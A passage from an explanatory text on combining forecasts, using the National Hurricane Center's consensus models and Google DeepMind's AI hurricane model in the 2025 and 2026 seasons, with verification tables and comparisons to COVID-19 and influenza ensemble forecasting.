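The HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), named after the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program, gives unequal weights to the models it combines. *The National Hurricane Center Tropical Cyclone Model Guidance Suite* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2022) reports that NHC sets these weights by multiple linear regression on the previous few seasons. The regression finds the weights that would have minimized the combined forecast's squared error over those seasons.

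Suppose a regression on two models' past wind forecasts gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and adds a constant of 4 knots, because both models tend to forecast winds that are too weak. If they now forecast 100 and 90 knots, the corrected consensus is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 + 4 = 100 knots, compared with 95 knots for an equal average.

Regression, unlike Hedge, also accounts for overlap between models. If two models always make the same errors, Hedge gives each the weight it would give either one alone, so together they count double. Regression gives the pair the weight of one model, because the second adds no information. But when models are similar but not identical, regression needs a lot of data to divide the weight between them reliably, and HCCA has 11 members to weight.

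*A Description of the Real-Time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)* (Simon, Penny and colleagues, 2018) reports that HCCA was the most skilful model for Atlantic tracks up to 48 hours ahead in 2015. HCCA gave its largest track weights that year to the European Centre's model and the average of a set of GFS runs.

Trained weights have not always beaten equal ones. In the Atlantic in 2025, HCCA's track errors were 11 to 15% smaller than those of the simple average at every lead time (the time between a forecast and the moment it describes). Another corrected consensus, the Florida State Super Ensemble, did worse than the simple average at five days, with an error of 229 nautical miles compared with the average's 190. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the simple average was slightly better than HCCA at the longer lead times over the 2023 to 2025 seasons.

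### Testing a model before relying on it

DeMaria and colleagues describe two kinds of model runs. Production runs normally change only once a year, and "quasi-production" runs let NHC evaluate a model before promoting it. Forecasters can see both kinds in real time, so a model still under evaluation can influence the official forecast. HCCA still had quasi-production status in 2021, six years after its strong results in the Atlantic.

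NHC can also run an old model and its replacement side by side. It did this in 2016 with two simple models that move a storm along with the surrounding winds, and switched to the newer one in 2017.

DeepMind's model reached forecasters faster. Hogsett and Santos, in *NOAA Updates on Science and Technology*, describe a research agreement under which NHC worked with Google on training data, output formats and checking the model's forecasts. Dan Brown, NHC's operations chief, told AFP that the center began using AI models in operations in late June 2025 (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026). For most of the 2025 season, forecasters did not know how much weight to give the new model, according to Norcross in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*.

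The results then led NHC to change its consensus models. In April 2026, *New Publication* (2026), from CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, announced work to rebuild both the simple averages and HCCA to include DeepMind's model. By June the model was in the simple averages for track, intensity and wind-field size, but not in the published list of HCCA's members. An equal average can include a new model immediately, whereas a regression needs enough of the model's past forecasts to estimate a weight.

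### The 2025 season

Cangialosi and colleagues compared the models only on forecasts that all of them had made. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five in the eastern Pacific, so the comparison leaves those out. These are the average track errors in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km):

| Ocean basin | Forecast | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
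|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | Official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic | DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Atlantic | HCCA | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| Eastern Pacific | Official | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific | DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Eastern Pacific | HCCA | 26.3 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 121.3 |

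DeepMind's advantage appeared at different lead times in the two basins. In the Atlantic, its errors were 15 to 18% smaller than the official forecast's from one to three days ahead, but slightly larger at five days, where HCCA did best. In the eastern Pacific, it had no advantage at one day and its largest, 27%, at four days.

The intensity errors, in knots (1 knot is 1.15 mph), give a different ranking:

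| Ocean basin | Forecast | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | Official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| Atlantic | DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Atlantic | HCCA | 9.2 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| Eastern Pacific | Official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| Eastern Pacific | DeepMind | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
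| Eastern Pacific | HCCA | 7.2 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 14.1 |

DeepMind's model was about as good as the official forecast in the Atlantic, but in the eastern Pacific it was worse than both the official forecast and HCCA at every lead time. An oversight layer that weighted the model only by its Atlantic track forecasts would have given too much weight to its Pacific wind forecasts.

Some public claims don't match these figures. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (February 2026), Hogsett described the official forecast as more skilful than any individual model, but in 2025 it was not more skilful than DeepMind's at forecasting tracks. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that DeepMind had beaten the official intensity forecast over most forecast periods, but in the Atlantic it did so at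 only three of the eight lead times.

Raw errors also depend on how difficult a season's storms are. NHC therefore calculates skill, which, like regret, accounts for that difficulty. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the climate record. In 2025, the official three-day intensity error for the Atlantic was 15.8 knots, up from an average of 10.9 over the previous five years. But the baseline's error rose from 19.2 to 31.6 knots, so skill increased from 43 to 50%.

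### What the forecasters add

NHC's forecasters see the output of DeepMind's model before they decide on the official forecast, so the two forecasts are not independent. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) write in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* that AI ensembles and better regional models gave forecasters the confidence to predict faster strengthening. An ensemble is a set of runs of one model that shows a range of possible outcomes.

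NHC's forecasters seem to have both relied on DeepMind's model and improved on it when forecasting Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. While Melissa was still a Category 1 hurricane, NHC forecast that it would reach Category 5, the highest category. NHC had never made such a forecast before, and KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, a CNN report, attributes the decision largely to DeepMind's projections. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that the official intensity forecasts for Melissa were more accurate than those of every model, including DeepMind's, up to four days ahead.

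One possible reason is that forecasters have information that the model lacks. Brown pointed out that an algorithm does not use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. This would matter most at short range, and DeepMind's intensity errors 12 hours ahead were about 16% larger than the official forecast's in both basins. Forecasters also did better than the models at detecting rapid intensification, a rise in winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours.

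Measuring the forecasters' contribution properly would require a control group, such as a second team forecasting the same storms without DeepMind's output. Comparing 2025 with earlier years is not a substitute, because the storms, the other models and the available observations also changed. Nobody can tell from the record how many lives or how much money the better forecasts saved, because nobody observed the same storms with worse forecasts.

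A fixed formula, such as an equal average that includes DeepMind's model, is easier to evaluate than a forecaster's judgment. An analyst can apply the formula to the forecasts recorded in 2025, but nobody can reconstruct what a forecaster would have decided after seeing different advice.

Forecasters also try to be consistent as well as accurate. They avoid moving the forecast back and forth because people must make costly decisions between updates. Suppose the models move a predicted landfall 100 nautical miles east, and forecasters respond by moving the official forecast half the remaining distance every six hours. If the change is real, the official forecast is 50 miles behind at first and 12.5 miles behind 12 hours later. If the models move back after six hours, the official forecast has moved 50 miles in the wrong direction rather than 100. Over the 2023–25 seasons, the official track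 forecasts were more consistent than HCCA and the main physics-based models that Cangialosi and colleagues compared.

DeepMind's lower average error therefore does not prove that publishing its output unchanged would serve the public better. For the same reason, if stability matters, the oversight layer's loss should include it. The electricity desk could do this by penalizing each plan for any purchases it reverses from the previous hour.

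### The 2026 season

NHC has not yet published its official 2026 verification. The most detailed figures so far come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, and cover the season up to 6 September. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model across the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific combined, and beat the official forecast by as much as 30% at five days. DeepMind roughly matched the official forecast on intensity, where HCCA did best.

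This second season makes luck a less likely explanation for DeepMind's success at forecasting storm tracks. But the combined figures probably reflect Pacific storms more than Atlantic ones. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only ten named storms and one hurricane in the Atlantic. The eastern Pacific alone had 20 named storms, ten of which became hurricanes, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026).

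The one Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, came after Franklin's cut-off date. Three days before landfall, the European and American physics-based models predicted that it would come ashore near Louisiana or Mississippi. DeepMind's model predicted landfall in Florida from the first advisory, and NHC kept its own forecast close to the model's. Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. According to Google DeepMind's own figures, the model's predicted landfall was within 60 km of the actual location throughout the last three days before landfall.

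NHC's director, Michael Brennan, said forecasters trusted the model because the physics-based models were inconsistent from run to run and the AI models had proved fairly reliable. But the forecasters did not follow DeepMind on everything. Brennan said the official intensity forecasts for Isaias were 20 to 40% more accurate than DeepMind's, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026). He also said the model had done poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific.

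Consistency also varied from storm to storm. Brennan found the AI models steadier than the others for Isaias. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed near Hawaii in September, DeepMind had the lowest average track error, but its early forecasts shifted erratically. Franklin judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

### When a newcomer beats the consensus

After 2025, NHC had to decide how much to trust a new model that had beaten both the established consensus and the official forecast on most track measures. The three-day Atlantic comparison used 103 forecasts, but they were weaker evidence than 103 independent forecasts would be, because they came from at most 11 named storms and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share their errors. If a new model beat the official forecast in 8 of 11 storms, that would be only weak evidence that it was better,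 since a fair coin comes up heads at least 8 times in 11 tosses about 11% of the time.

One unusual storm can also change a season's average. Local 10 reported that Melissa alone raised the GFS's Atlantic track errors by roughly 20 to 30% in forecasts four to seven days ahead.

Hedge would still have shifted heavily towards the newcomer, DeepMind. Starting from equal weights, it would have ended the season with about 70% of the weight on DeepMind, 20% on HCCA and 10% on the simple average. This calculation uses the 103 three-day track forecasts for the Atlantic, counts an error of 500 nautical miles as a loss of 1, and sets the learning rate to suit three advisers and 103 rounds. It assumes that no single error exceeded 500 miles. A smaller limit would favour DeepMind more strongly.

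Hedge's weights take no account of whether the advisers' errors cancel out, which matters when a layer averages forecasts. Suppose a newcomer's typical error is 65 nautical miles, and each of five older models has a typical error of 100. These are close to the three-day figures for 2025. Suppose also that the newcomer's errors are unrelated to the others'. Treating the typical errors as root-mean-square values gives:

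| Older models' errors | Newcomer alone | Equal average of all six | Best weight for the newcomer | Error with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 65 | 39 | 32% | 37 |
| Correlated at 0.8 | 65 | 77 | 67% | 53 |

In the first case, an equal average is nearly as good as the best weighting, so the layer loses little by being cautious. In the second, the older models mostly make the same mistakes, and an equal average is worse than using the new model alone. The 2025 Atlantic season looks closer to the second case. The equal average missed by 98.8 nautical miles at three days, hardly better than the 100.4 of the best physics-based forecast. NHC may therefore have been too cautious in giving DeepMind's model one-sixth of the track average, although its forecasters could still rely on the model more heavily, as they did for Isaias.

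Even when the older models are highly correlated, the best weight for the new one is 67% rather than 100%, because the others still correct some of its errors. DeepMind's August 2026 paper in Nature, as quoted in *WeatherNext*, likewise reports that adding its model substantially improved a weighted average. Much of that evidence comes from the model's developer, but NHC forecasters co-wrote the paper.

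Forecasting services have other reasons to keep the older models running. Hogsett and Santos note that the best model often varies from season to season. Fixed Share handles this situation by keeping any adviser's weight from falling too low. DeepMind's model also depends on physics-based forecasting, because it starts each forecast from the European Centre's analysis of the current weather. If that analysis is wrong, the AI forecast may be wrong in the same way. If an oversight layer stopped collecting the other forecasts, it would also be harder to detect that its preferred model had got worse.

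A model's track record may also come from a version that no longer exists. Google updated the part of its system that tracks hurricanes in September 2025, during the season in which the system earned its reputation, and has since introduced a newer model, WeatherNext 3. An oversight layer can run a new version on past storms to build a longer record, but the test is fair only for storms that were not in that version's training data.

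DeepMind's success is also weak evidence about other AI models. The European Centre's AI model predicted storm tracks very well in 2025 but had essentially no skill at predicting intensity. In August 2026, the Centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size when its developers applied it to 2025 storms.

The most defensible response to such a newcomer is to give it a large weight quickly, but to set the weight separately for each kind of prediction. The 2025 results justified giving DeepMind much more than an equal weight for Atlantic tracks one to three days ahead, but no more than an equal weight for intensity in the eastern Pacific. The electricity desk could treat a new system, D, the same way. If D has forecast demand better than A, B and C for a year but has no better record on reserves, the desk can rely on D for the amount to buy and still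 use the others to set the reserve.

### Epidemics and unstable rankings

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected short-term forecasts of cases and deaths from many research teams and combined them into one. In a 2023 paper, Ray and co-authors compared ways of doing this. Some methods gave more weight to teams that had recently done well, while the simplest took the median of all the forecasts, counting each team equally.

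Some forecasts occasionally failed to match the reported data, and the teams' relative performance changed over time. Under these conditions, the equally weighted median was a good choice for decision-makers who needed dependable forecasts. Trained weights could still help where some teams had consistently done well.

A median protects against isolated mistakes. If five teams forecast 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050 and 6,000 deaths, the mean is 1,980, but the median is 1,000. Trained weights protect against the outlier only if that team already has a poor record. They can also give too much weight to a model that projects steady growth, which may rank first while cases rise and then miss the peak badly.

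Mathis and co-authors reported in 2024 on two seasons of FluSight, a US project in which teams forecast weekly influenza hospital admissions. A combination of the teams' forecasts ranked second for accuracy in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. Only 6 of 23 models beat a simple baseline in the first season, compared with 12 of 18 in the second. A health agency could use the combined forecast without knowing in advance which team would do best. However, it became less reliable when admissions changed rapidly, which is when hospitals most need a warning.
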